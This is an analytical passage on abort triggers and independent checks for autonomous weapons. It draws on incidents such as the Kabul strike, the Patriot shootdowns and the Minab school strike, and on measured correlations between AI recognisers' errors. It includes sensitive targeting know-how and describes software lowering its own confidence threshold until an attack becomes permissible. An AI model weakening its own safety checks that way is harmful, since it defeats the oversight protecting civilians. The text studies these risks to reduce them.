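With a single trigger at 10%, about two out of three aborts are mistakes, even though the trigger never misses an object it should catch. The trigger may also prevent fewer than 50 wrongful attacks. If the targeting software misses 2% of the objects it should reject, it would reject 49 of the 50 on its own. The trigger then prevents at most one wrongful attack while stopping 95 lawful ones. By the earlier formula, this is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is more than 95 times as bad as losing a lawful one. Many people would accept that ratio when the wrong target is a full bus, but a commander short of weapons may not.

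A drone that aborts an attack can circle and try again if it has enough fuel, and a second look may settle a doubt caused by glare or a bad angle. But each new look also gives the system another chance to accept a wrong target. If it has a 2% chance of mistaking a bus for a target on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in five passes is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A designer who allows repeated attempts therefore has to limit their number or raise the acceptance threshold each time.

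### Pressure to loosen the trigger

Users who see mostly false aborts have a reason to lower the threshold or switch the trigger off. There appears to be no public case of this with an autonomous weapon, but other industries have documented examples, including the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash, Uber's developers were worried about false alarms, so they programmed a one-second pause between detecting an emergency and braking hard. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the pause used up most of the remaining time. Uber removed the pause after the crash.

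In August 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The island's air traffic control had a system that warns of aircraft flying too low, but the Federal Aviation Administration had disabled it over almost the whole area around the airport because it gave too many unnecessary warnings.

Changing one number may be enough to make a weapon attack with less certainty. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the accepted chance of a wrongful attack from 1% to 10%. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if a modified weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from the version that officials approved. Whether a lower threshold counts as a substantial difference is open to interpretation. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* contains Congress's legislation on the notification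 of waivers to the directive.

Software can also lower its own threshold. In Azran and Keren's planning experiments, the software searched for the highest target probability at which some plan would work for every interpretation in the set. If no plan worked at 99%, it lowered the target and tried a smaller set. This raised the success rate in the grocery scenes to 80.0%, from 70.7% when the robot planned from its best guess alone. The method makes sense for a robot that has to put the milk somewhere, but a weapon always has the option of not attacking. If a weapon's software kept shrinking the set until an attack became permissible, it would discard the interpretations that should have stopped the attack.

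## The view that the independent judgement must come from outside the weapon

Every abort trigger considered so far relies on the weapon's own sensors. On a fourth view, a semantic stop is independent of targeting only if someone or something outside the weapon judges what the target is. For the bus, that could be a supervisor who watches the attack, a signal the bus transmits, or a record of civilian sites analysts compiled before the flight.

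A human supervisor has the most support in print as the source of independent judgement. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares weapons that wait for a person's approval before each attack with weapons that do not. He calls the person a natural fail-safe, because an operator who notices a failure can halt the weapon before it does more damage. Without an operator, a faulty weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every weapon of the same type might do so at once. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, also want people to remain a "fail-safe actor". They would make a high level of human control the default and allow less only for particular weapons and uses that states had agreed on. Treating signals and records as solutions to the same problem is an inference.

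### The operator's view of the target

Some loitering munitions have a wave-off function, which lets the operator call off an attack after the weapon has started its final dive. The weapon then climbs away and circles, or turns to another target. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertises this function, and Israel Aerospace Industries offers a similar one on its Harop. The operator follows the attack on video from the weapon's camera. By contrast, the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar transmitters, can search without an operator for up to nine hours, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini.

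Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that live video leaves only a small window for redirecting a weapon, and that stress and bias affect how people use it. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. The drone in the earlier example flies at 150 km/h and needs three seconds to turn clear of the bus. If the operator takes four seconds to recognise the bus and decide, and reaction and radio delays add another second, the operator must start eight seconds before impact, about 330 metres away. At that distance, a camera with 640 pixels across a 32-degree view shows the side of a bus about 40 pixels long and a person beside it about six pixels tall.

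An operator who sees only the weapon's own video counts, in the degrees of separation described earlier, as a separate model on the same camera. The operator is unusually different from the recogniser, since a person has seen thousands of buses that were not in its training pictures and is unlikely to mistake one for a carrier because of a cage on its roof. But the camera's limits affect both, and the operator sees less detail than the onboard recogniser because the video is compressed for the radio link.

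The display can make the operator's judgement more dependent on the recogniser. If software draws a box marked "carrier" around the bus, the operator sees the recogniser's classification before judging the image. A designer could instead show the unmarked image and require the operator to name the object before the label appears.

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures, repeated by Air Force Times, that compare human analysts with Maven, the Palantir software that US forces use to find and manage targets. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. Suppose a supervisor wrongly accepts 16% of the objects that the weapon should not attack, and these errors are independent of the targeting software's. Then 3.2 of the 20 wrongful attacks in the earlier example get through, fewer than the 4.5 that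 got past a separately built recogniser with a 2% miss rate. But if the supervisor misses half of the 15 errors in hard scenes and one of the 5 in easy scenes, 8.5 get through. No public figure appears to exist for how well operators judge the images that a weapon's recogniser got wrong.

People also make such mistakes without software. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), an American military research organisation, reported in 2018 that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA concluded that having a person at the trigger would not remove the risk. American and allied forces had done better by moving work to an earlier stage, for instance by learning what normal civilian activity looked like in a place.

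### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021 a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the strike team believed the driver was about to attack the airport too. He was an Afghan employee of an American aid organisation. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

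Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated. His report is classified, but the Department of the Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it. The team had judged the car a threat mainly by interpreting intelligence and watching the car and its occupants for eight hours. Said found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief.

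Before launch, the team also checked for civilians near the car, and got that wrong as well. *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann) reports evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch. According to The Washington Times (2021), the surveillance video showed a child, but Said thought analysts could easily have missed it. The team therefore checked for civilians using the same video, and holding the same belief about the car, as when it chose the target.

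Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said's investigators found this evidence in the same data that the strike team had. A second look was therefore useful even though it relied on the same sensor, but the investigators had weeks and did not start from the belief that the car carried a bomb. The operator of a diving munition has seconds to judge a target that the weapon has already selected.

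Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, better sharing of the overall picture during an operation, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. At his briefing he suggested placing a "red team" beside the strike team to challenge its assessment. The red team would be a second group of people watching the same video but starting from a different assumption. An outside warning came too late. CNN reported that September that the CIA had warned of possible children at the site only seconds before the missile hit.

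### Patriot batteries in the Iraq war

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and software track and classify aircraft and missiles, and can recommend or carry out an engagement. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. In both cases, the Americans had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile.

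*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the board of inquiry report published by the British Ministry of Defence in 2004, found that the Patriot software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Their check was hardly independent, because it relied on a display that already contained the classification error.

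Two other safeguards did not depend on that classification. The Tornado carried a transponder that should have replied to the battery's radio challenges, but it did not reply to the encrypted one. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew also lacked the wider air picture that would have helped them recognise the Tornado. These safeguards failed for reasons unrelated to the flight path, and they had failed before anyone needed them. A second channel gives no protection when it isn't working, however independent its design. The board's recommendations covered the classification criteria, the rules for engaging suspected anti-radiation missiles, crew training, and procedures for checking transponders.

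In 2005, the US Defense Science Board's Task Force on Patriot System Performance reported that the encrypted identification mode had performed very poorly, and that exercises had revealed the problem before the war. The panel wanted the armed forces to repair the mode, give batteries the air picture from other sensors, and move from largely automatic operation to more control by operators. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so there may have been millions of encounters, each with a chance of error. With a joint miss rate of one in a million, a million encounters would still lead to the loss of one friendly aircraft on average.

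### Identification signals

The Tornado's transponder was an identification friend or foe device. An interrogator on the ground, a ship or an aircraft sends a coded radio challenge, and a friendly transponder sends back a coded reply. In the encrypted military modes, only a transponder with the current key can give a valid reply. Because this method doesn't depend on recognising the target's appearance, darkness, camouflage and gaps in the training pictures do not matter. An abort trigger could likewise call off an attack whenever the target gave a valid reply.

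A transponder reply is a good reason to abort, but a missing reply is much harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones pass an air-defence battery, and 2% of the friendly transponders fail. The battery gets no reply from 20 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones. Two-thirds of the aircraft that don't reply are therefore friendly, so a missing reply is a poor reason to fire.

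A correct outside judgement can exist and still not reach the people about to shoot. This happened over northern Iraq in 1994, when two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The Air Force's investigation found that the helicopters were transmitting the wrong code for the zone. The F-15 pilots then flew close enough to look, and mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. Cummings adds in Technology and Society that someone aboard an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but had not told the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters.

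Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to cancel an attack, also has an annex on identifying medical units and transports. It provides for flashing blue lights on medical aircraft, radio messages that announce medical transports, and transponder codes. A red cross on an ambulance roof has the same purpose, but a weapon still depends on its camera to recognise it. These signs only help attackers recognise protection that the law already gives, so a hospital does not become a lawful target because its emblem or signal is missing.

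The main weakness of signals is that many civilian objects don't send them. Armed forces can fit transponders to their own aircraft and vehicles, which makes signals a good safeguard against friendly fire. Airliners carry transponders and most large merchant ships broadcast their identity, but buses, cars and pedestrians have no equivalent. If one of the 20 objects that the policy wrongly attacks is an ambulance with a working transmitter, a perfect receiver still leaves 19 wrongful attacks. Civilians may also be unwilling to broadcast their position in a war if they doubt that the listener will spare them. The weapon also needs a receiver, which the Molniya drones reportedly lack.

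False signals would not directly endanger the bus, because they would only make the weapon abort attacks on legitimate targets. The law of war prohibits killing or capturing an enemy by feigning protected status, but if soldiers often faked the signal anyway, attackers would have a reason to ignore it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Intelligence that analysts gathered before the flight also doesn't depend on the weapon's camera. A user could load a list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, and the weapon could abort if its aim point lay within 200 metres of one. In flight, the weapon would only check the aim point's position against the list, because people would have already judged each site. A fixed list would not protect a moving bus, and it would protect a school only if the school's record was correct.

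On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll. Evidence points to an American Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a location its users choose before launch. The missile was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, and no abort trigger failed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a Maven user selects a weapon and orders the strike. The case is still useful because there were several checks on the target, and their sources of information are partly known.

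The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Defense Intelligence Agency's label for the building dated from that period, as Just Security explains. Satellite images later showed that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the fenced-off site had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database.

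A review that looked the building up in the same database could not have caught the error. It would have found the same label, however many people or programs repeated the search. The checks that could have helped used something else:

| Check | Evidence it uses | What happened at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the site in the target database again | The original label | Could only confirm the error |
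| Alert that a record is old | The date of the record | Officials reportedly ignored it |
| Analyst's note from 2019 | Later observation of the site | Stayed in an unconnected tool |
| Comparison with public maps | Data that other organisations collected | Some experts have proposed it since |

Software needs only a date to trigger the alert about old records, so the alert is closer to a timer than to a recogniser. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform included warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the simplest check worked, but people overrode it. The 2019 note contained the independent judgement that this view requires, but nobody had connected it to the decision.

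Outside sources can share an error too. In May 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, mistaking it for a Yugoslav military supply office, and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that the databases of sites to avoid did not contain the embassy's current location. The embassy had moved three years earlier, and checking several databases gave reviewers no extra protection because they all missed the move. A public map would have helped at Minab only if its data had been collected after the building became a school.

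How much AI contributed to the Minab school strike is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry were blaming outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

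The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. KEYT reported that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had held it since. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not yet ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Until the findings are public, these accounts of which check failed rest largely on anonymous officials.

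Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

### When the link is lost

The main objection to relying on a supervisor is that the weapon may be unable to reach one. Opponents jam radio links, and a drone that descends behind buildings or trees can lose its signal even without jamming. Some engagements are also too short for a person to contribute much. A designer can address the lost link by requiring the weapon to abort when it fails. For example, the operator's station could send an authenticated permission every second, and the weapon could disarm its warhead and turn away if none arrived for two seconds.

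Such a trigger needs only a receiver, a clock and a way to authenticate the message, not a recogniser. It is also safe if the permission signal stops, because the weapon then loses its authority to attack. By contrast, the Patriot crew lost a reason not to shoot when the Tornado's transponder did not answer. However, if the station sends permission automatically, the signal proves only that the radio works. To show that someone is watching, the operator might have to hold down a switch throughout the final approach.

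The Pentagon has used a weaker form of this rule. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. They could still attack targets an operator had already selected, so the rule would not have protected a bus that an operator had mistaken for a carrier before the link failed.

If a weapon aborts whenever it loses its link, the number of lawful attacks lost depends on where links fail. Suppose a supervisor with a working link stops 70% of the 20 wrongful attacks, and the link fails on 30% of all approaches. If the weapon continues without the link, 10.2 wrongful attacks occur. If it aborts, 4.2 occur, but the user also loses 300 of every 1,000 lawful attacks, or 50 for each additional wrongful attack prevented.

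The trade-off is worse if jamming is concentrated around military targets, which is likely when soldiers mount jammers on their vehicles. If the link fails on 60% of approaches to real carriers but only 10% of those to buses and other protected objects, the rule prevents 2 wrongful attacks and 600 lawful ones. An opponent who knew about the rule could defend a tank with a jammer alone. Armed forces put targeting software on drones partly to get past jamming, so they have a strong reason to reject the rule.

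Operators can still supervise some weapons despite radio jamming. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries video and commands that jamming cannot interrupt. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but a break can trigger an abort just as a lost radio signal can.

Outside judgement is harder to provide in short engagements. Aborting whenever the operator has no time to respond would not suit a ship's missile defences, because a wrong abort can be as bad as a wrongful attack. For such weapons, people have to make most of the outside judgement before the engagement, for instance by keeping civilian traffic out of the area or telling the crew which friendly aircraft will pass.

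## Whether separately built recognisers fail on the same scenes

The four views disagree partly about how often a second recogniser is wrong about the same object as the first, which experiments can measure. The correlation of 0.3 between the two channels' misses in the earlier examples was only an illustration. Researchers have measured shared errors between models that classify farmland, detect traffic, and answer questions about photographs or from exams. These studies did not involve weapons, so applying their results to the bus is an inference.

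### Three measures of shared errors

Suppose two recognisers label the same 1,000 images. Each gets 100 wrong, and 40 of these errors fall on the same images. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10. The correlation is the excess of 30 divided by the largest possible excess, 90, which gives 0.33. The overlap is the 40 shared errors divided by the 160 images that at least one recogniser got wrong, which gives 0.25. Agreement when wrong is the proportion of shared errors where both recognisers gave the same wrong label. If they did so on 30 of the 40, it is 75%.

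The correlation can be put directly into the joint-failure formula, but an overlap J has to be combined with the error rates. If both recognisers have error rate p, both are wrong with probability 2pJ / (1 + J). An overlap from one setting can't be applied to another, because overlap rises with the error rate even when the errors are independent. Two independent recognisers have an overlap of 0.01 if each is wrong 2% of the time, and 0.23 if each is wrong 38% of the time.

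Agreement when wrong cannot go into the formula because it does not measure how often both recognisers are wrong. It still matters for an abort trigger, because even a trigger that mistakes the bus for a truck will abort the attack if trucks are not permitted targets. A shared error leads to a wrongful attack only if both wrong labels are permitted targets.

The simplest measure, how often two models are both right or both wrong, mostly reflects their accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, notes that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time still agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected if the models were independent. For two models with the same error rate, kappa equals the correlation, so it can also be used in the formula.

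### Ten architectures on one aerial image

The clearest case of different designs failing together comes from *Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten methods on a well-known aerial image of farmland in Salinas, California. The image records 204 wavelength bands for each pixel, where an ordinary colour camera records three. Each method assigned every pixel to one of 16 types of land cover. The methods ranged from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to convolutional networks and a transformer. All had the same tuning budget, and a buffer separated the training areas from the test areas because neighbouring pixels in a field are nearly identical.

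The methods differed in accuracy, with scores from 0.675 to 0.848 on a scale from 0 to 1, a spread eleven times larger than the variation between training runs. But they failed on largely the same pixels. The average overlap between two methods' errors was 0.471, and among the four best methods it was 0.537. In one training run, all ten methods misclassified 1,779 of the 39,191 test pixels. Every method misclassified 1,156 of these in all five runs, which used different random seeds. If each method had independently misclassified 30% of the pixels, the expected number misclassified by all ten in a single run would be less than one.

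Faghih and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in the sensor data. In about 83% of the wrong answers on the 1,779 pixels, the methods assigned pixels of class 8 ("grapes untrained" in the dataset's key) to class 15 ("vinyard untrained"). Both classes are vines. Random variation in training cannot explain these errors, because they persist through five seeds. Neighbouring fields cannot explain them either, because the two classes are never close enough to appear in the same window. All ten methods received the same spectrum for each pixel, so if the two kinds of vine reflect light almost identically, no classifier can recover the difference.

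However, the ten methods also learned from the same labelled pixels, so an unrepresentative training area or a mistaken label could produce the same pattern. The study also covers only one scene, split in one way between training and test data. It therefore gives stronger evidence that changing the architecture does not remove the shared errors than that the sensor causes them. A weapon designer faces the same problem in either case, because a trigger with a new architecture but the same camera and training pictures would keep both possible causes. Stationary fields are very different from moving vehicles, but the two kinds of vine resemble the ICRC's example of a borrowed utility truck and an identical civilian one.

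### Seventeen models with fewer than three effective voters

Buying the second recogniser from another developer changes more than the architecture. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 20,001 questions about photographs. The models came from eight families, and models within a family share much of their design and training. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. On two other sets of questions, the averages across families were 0.46 and 0.58.

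Bugaud also calculated how many independent models would be as diverse as these 17. The calculation starts with a table of the correlations between every pair of models, with 17 rows, 17 columns and ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table, λ1 to λ17, show how much of the variation in the models' results follows each of 17 separate patterns, and they add up to 17. The effective number of voters is:

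N = (λ1 + … + λ17)² / (λ1² + … + λ17²)

If the models' errors were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and N would be 17² / 17 = 17. If all the models always failed together, one eigenvalue would be 17, the rest would be zero, and N would be 1. In Bugaud's data the largest eigenvalue accounts for 58% of the total, and N is 2.86. Readers can check this result without computing eigenvalues, because N also equals 17 / (1 + 16 × the average squared correlation), which is about 2.9 for correlations around 0.55.

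Another common formula for the effective number, which Bugaud uses elsewhere in the paper, uses the average correlation instead of its square and would give about 1.7. The effective number describes redundancy and is not a failure probability. On GQA, one of the other sets of questions, it is 2.49 and the models' average error rate is 42%. At that error rate, 2.49 independent models would all fail on about 12% of the questions, but all 17 models failed on about 17%. A designer with two channels should use the correlation between them rather than the effective number.

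Adding models can also make a vote worse. On 2.5% of the photograph questions, the best single model was right but a weighted vote of all 17 was wrong. An abort trigger could avoid this by stopping the attack whenever any model disagreed. But all 17 models were right on only 42% of the questions, so such a trigger would cause many false aborts.

Running the same model again adds even less. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports a test in which six models followed coloured paths through 300 images, three times each. The average kappa between runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across models. When two runs were both wrong, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours 42% to 74% of the time.

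### More accurate models and their remaining errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models on another 14,042. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%.

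Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. In the smaller group, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the link with accuracy, because strong models would agree on the true answer and be marked wrong together.

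This result is about text and measures how often models agree when they are wrong, so it can't be used to work out a joint miss rate for a weapon. It does suggest that, as recognisers improve, their individual mistakes may disappear sooner than their shared ones. The vineyard study is consistent with this, since the four best methods had the larger overlap. In the earlier example, halving both miss rates roughly halved the 6.3 wrongful attacks because the correlation stayed at 0.3. If the correlation had risen to 0.6 at the same time, about 6.0 would have remained.

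### Noise, smoke and darkness

Recognition is easier when images are clear. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 273 multiple-choice questions that combined text and sound with pictures or video. They then damaged these inputs without removing them, for instance by adding visual noise, deleting words or muting part of the sound. Annotators discarded damaged pictures and recordings that people could no longer interpret.

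| Input | Average overlap of errors | Questions at least 10 of 14 models got wrong | Questions only one model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.17 | 17 | 44 |
| Heavy visual noise | 0.36 | 75 | 41 |
| Worst damage to text and vision | 0.42 | 103 | 35 |
| Worst damage to text, vision and sound | 0.49 | 122 | 28 |

Part of the rise in overlap is expected by chance, because heavy visual noise raised the models' average error rate from 26% to about 38%. At these error rates, the overlaps correspond to correlations of roughly 0.04 on clean inputs and 0.25 under noise. The clean figure is doubtful, because the question counts for clean inputs allow an average of at most 42 errors per model, while the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report imply about 71. The counts for noisy inputs are consistent with the reported accuracies. The data therefore give good support for shared errors under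 noise, but not for the size of the increase.

Damage to the inputs also made the models' confidence less useful. Four of the models reported low, medium or high confidence with each answer. On clean inputs, they reported high confidence in 12% to 23% of their wrong answers, depending on the model. Under the worst damage to all three inputs, this rose to between 28% and 35%. A weapon that attacked only at high confidence would therefore make more errors in these conditions, both because more answers would be wrong and because a larger share of the wrong answers would pass the confidence check. This is evidence against relying on a single system's reported confidence in poor conditions.

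Smoke and darkness remove information before the image reaches either recogniser, much as noise did in these tests. Jamming can similarly degrade the video an operator sees. Suppose that in clear air each channel misses 2% of demands and the correlation is 0.1, and that smoke raises these figures to 10% and 0.3. Wrongful attacks per 1,000 demands then rise from 2.4 to 37. If the correlation stayed at 0.1, they would rise only to 19. A correlation measured on clear days could therefore understate the danger in smoke.

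The models' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, and the human annotators' by 3.2, on questions whose original answer was still defensible after the worst damage to text and vision. This supports keeping a human supervisor even when the video is poor, though the annotators did not have to decide in seconds.

### Separate training data

The hyperspectral study did not settle how much separate training data would help. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, tested this with pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. Training the two networks on separate images reduced the correlation between their failures from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from 0.73 to 0.66 for photographs. Using different architectures for the two networks barely changed the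 correlation.

However, the networks in the separately trained pairs were also less accurate. For letters, average accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.7%, and the joint error rate given by the joint-failure formula stayed at about 6.5%. For photographs, accuracy fell from 72% to 66%, and the joint error rate rose from about 22% to 26%. The lower correlation brought no safety benefit in either case. A developer with plenty of data might keep both networks accurate, but one who must divide a small set of battlefield images could end up with two worse recognisers.

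Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to fail on different images. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. They also gave each network a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, as a simple imitation of different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently but still did not make the failures independent.

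The correlation also depended on how certain the networks were. For letters, even with separate training data, it was above 0.95 in the half of the images on which the two networks were most certain, and about 0.25 to 0.28 in the eighth on which they were least certain. These were small networks on easy images, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But they suggest that a second recogniser helps least against confident errors, which are the ones that pass a confidence threshold.

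### Cameras and lidar

A sensor with different physics can remove causes of error that a second network cannot. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether each detector found it. Their counts include the objects that both detectors missed, so the correlations in this table can be calculated from them with the joint-failure formula.

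| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Correlation | Share of camera misses that lidar catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 0.16 | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 0.29 | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 0.36 | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 0.51 | 24% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 0.40 | 42% |

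Near the car, the correlation of 0.16 is far below the 0.53 that Bugaud found between vision-language models from different families. The correlation rises with distance because a farther object covers fewer pixels and returns fewer laser pulses. Both sensors also sit on the same car, so a parked truck can block both views. The type of object matters too. The camera found and the laser sensor missed 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because small objects return few pulses.

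The miss rates are high partly because a detection counted only if it matched the object's labelled position closely enough. A miss here means failing to find an object, not mistaking a bus for a carrier, so the results bear most directly on a trigger that aborts when people are present. Lidar found 36% of the pedestrians that the camera missed. Cao and colleagues leave radar and thermal cameras to future work and could not analyse weather or lighting, so the figures do not show whether a thermal camera would make up for what an ordinary camera misses at dusk.

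The two detectors in this study ran separately. Many cars instead feed camera and lidar data into one network, which may not keep the two channels separate. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that two such networks lost 89% and 95% of their detection score when the lidar data was missing. Separate sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen or delayed frames that corrupt the data before the network combines it, and calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally.

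### The measured correlations in the bus example

The next table applies the measured correlations to the earlier example, in which each channel misses 2% of 1,000 demands. This assumes that a correlation measured at error rates between 9% and 77% also holds at 2%, which may be optimistic if the errors that remain in better models are mainly shared ones.

| Pair of channels | Correlation | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 demands | Coverage |
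|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar within 10 m (Cao and colleagues) | 0.16 | 3.5 | 82% |
| Camera and lidar beyond 50 m (Cao and colleagues) | 0.51 | 10.4 | 48% |
| Vision-language models from different families (Bugaud) | 0.53 | 10.8 | 46% |
| Letter classifiers with separate training data (Gottschalk and colleagues) | 0.58 | 11.8 | 41% |
| Vision-language models from one family (Bugaud) | 0.67 | 13.5 | 32% |
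| Letter classifiers with shared training data (Gottschalk and colleagues) | 0.71 | 14.3 | 28% |

All of these pairs do better than a single shared recogniser, which lets through 20 wrongful attacks, so a second recogniser is worth having if the weapon can carry it and the user accepts the false aborts. None has a correlation as low as the 0.08 or so needed to limit wrongful attacks to 2. The best pair's result also depends on short range, but the drone in the earlier example has to begin its turn 125 metres from the bus. At 10 metres, it is a quarter of a second from impact.

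## Whether independence survives an opponent who shapes the scene

Nobody in those measurements arranged a scene to make both recognisers fail. Hard scenes on a road arise by accident, but an opponent in war can take captured weapons apart, find out which scenes both channels misjudge, and create more of them. Every weapon with the same software will misjudge those scenes too, so even a carefully measured miss rate from trials may not hold in combat.

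Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the joint-miss formula to deliberate attacks. Their example is a computer network with two intrusion detectors, A and B. The detectors miss a particular attack x with probabilities θA(x) and θB(x), and P(x) is the probability that x is the next attack. Then:

P(both miss) = the sum, over all x, of P(x) × θA(x) × θB(x)

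For a weapon, x is a scene. The two θ functions depend on the recognisers, but P(x) depends partly on the opponent, who can make the worst scenes common without altering the weapon. The joint miss rate can then rise to the largest value of θA × θB among the scenes the opponent can produce.

In the earlier example with 5% hard scenes, two separately built recognisers let through about 4.5 wrongful attacks per 1,000 demands. If smoke and dust make every scene hard, so that each recogniser misses 30%, the number rises to 90. A camera and an infrared sensor with no hard scenes in common would let through only about 1.6, even if every scene were hard for the camera, because the infrared sensor would still miss just 0.53%. The opponent may cause an attack on the bus without intending to, since smoke used to hide a column of carriers also hides the windows of a bus on the same road.

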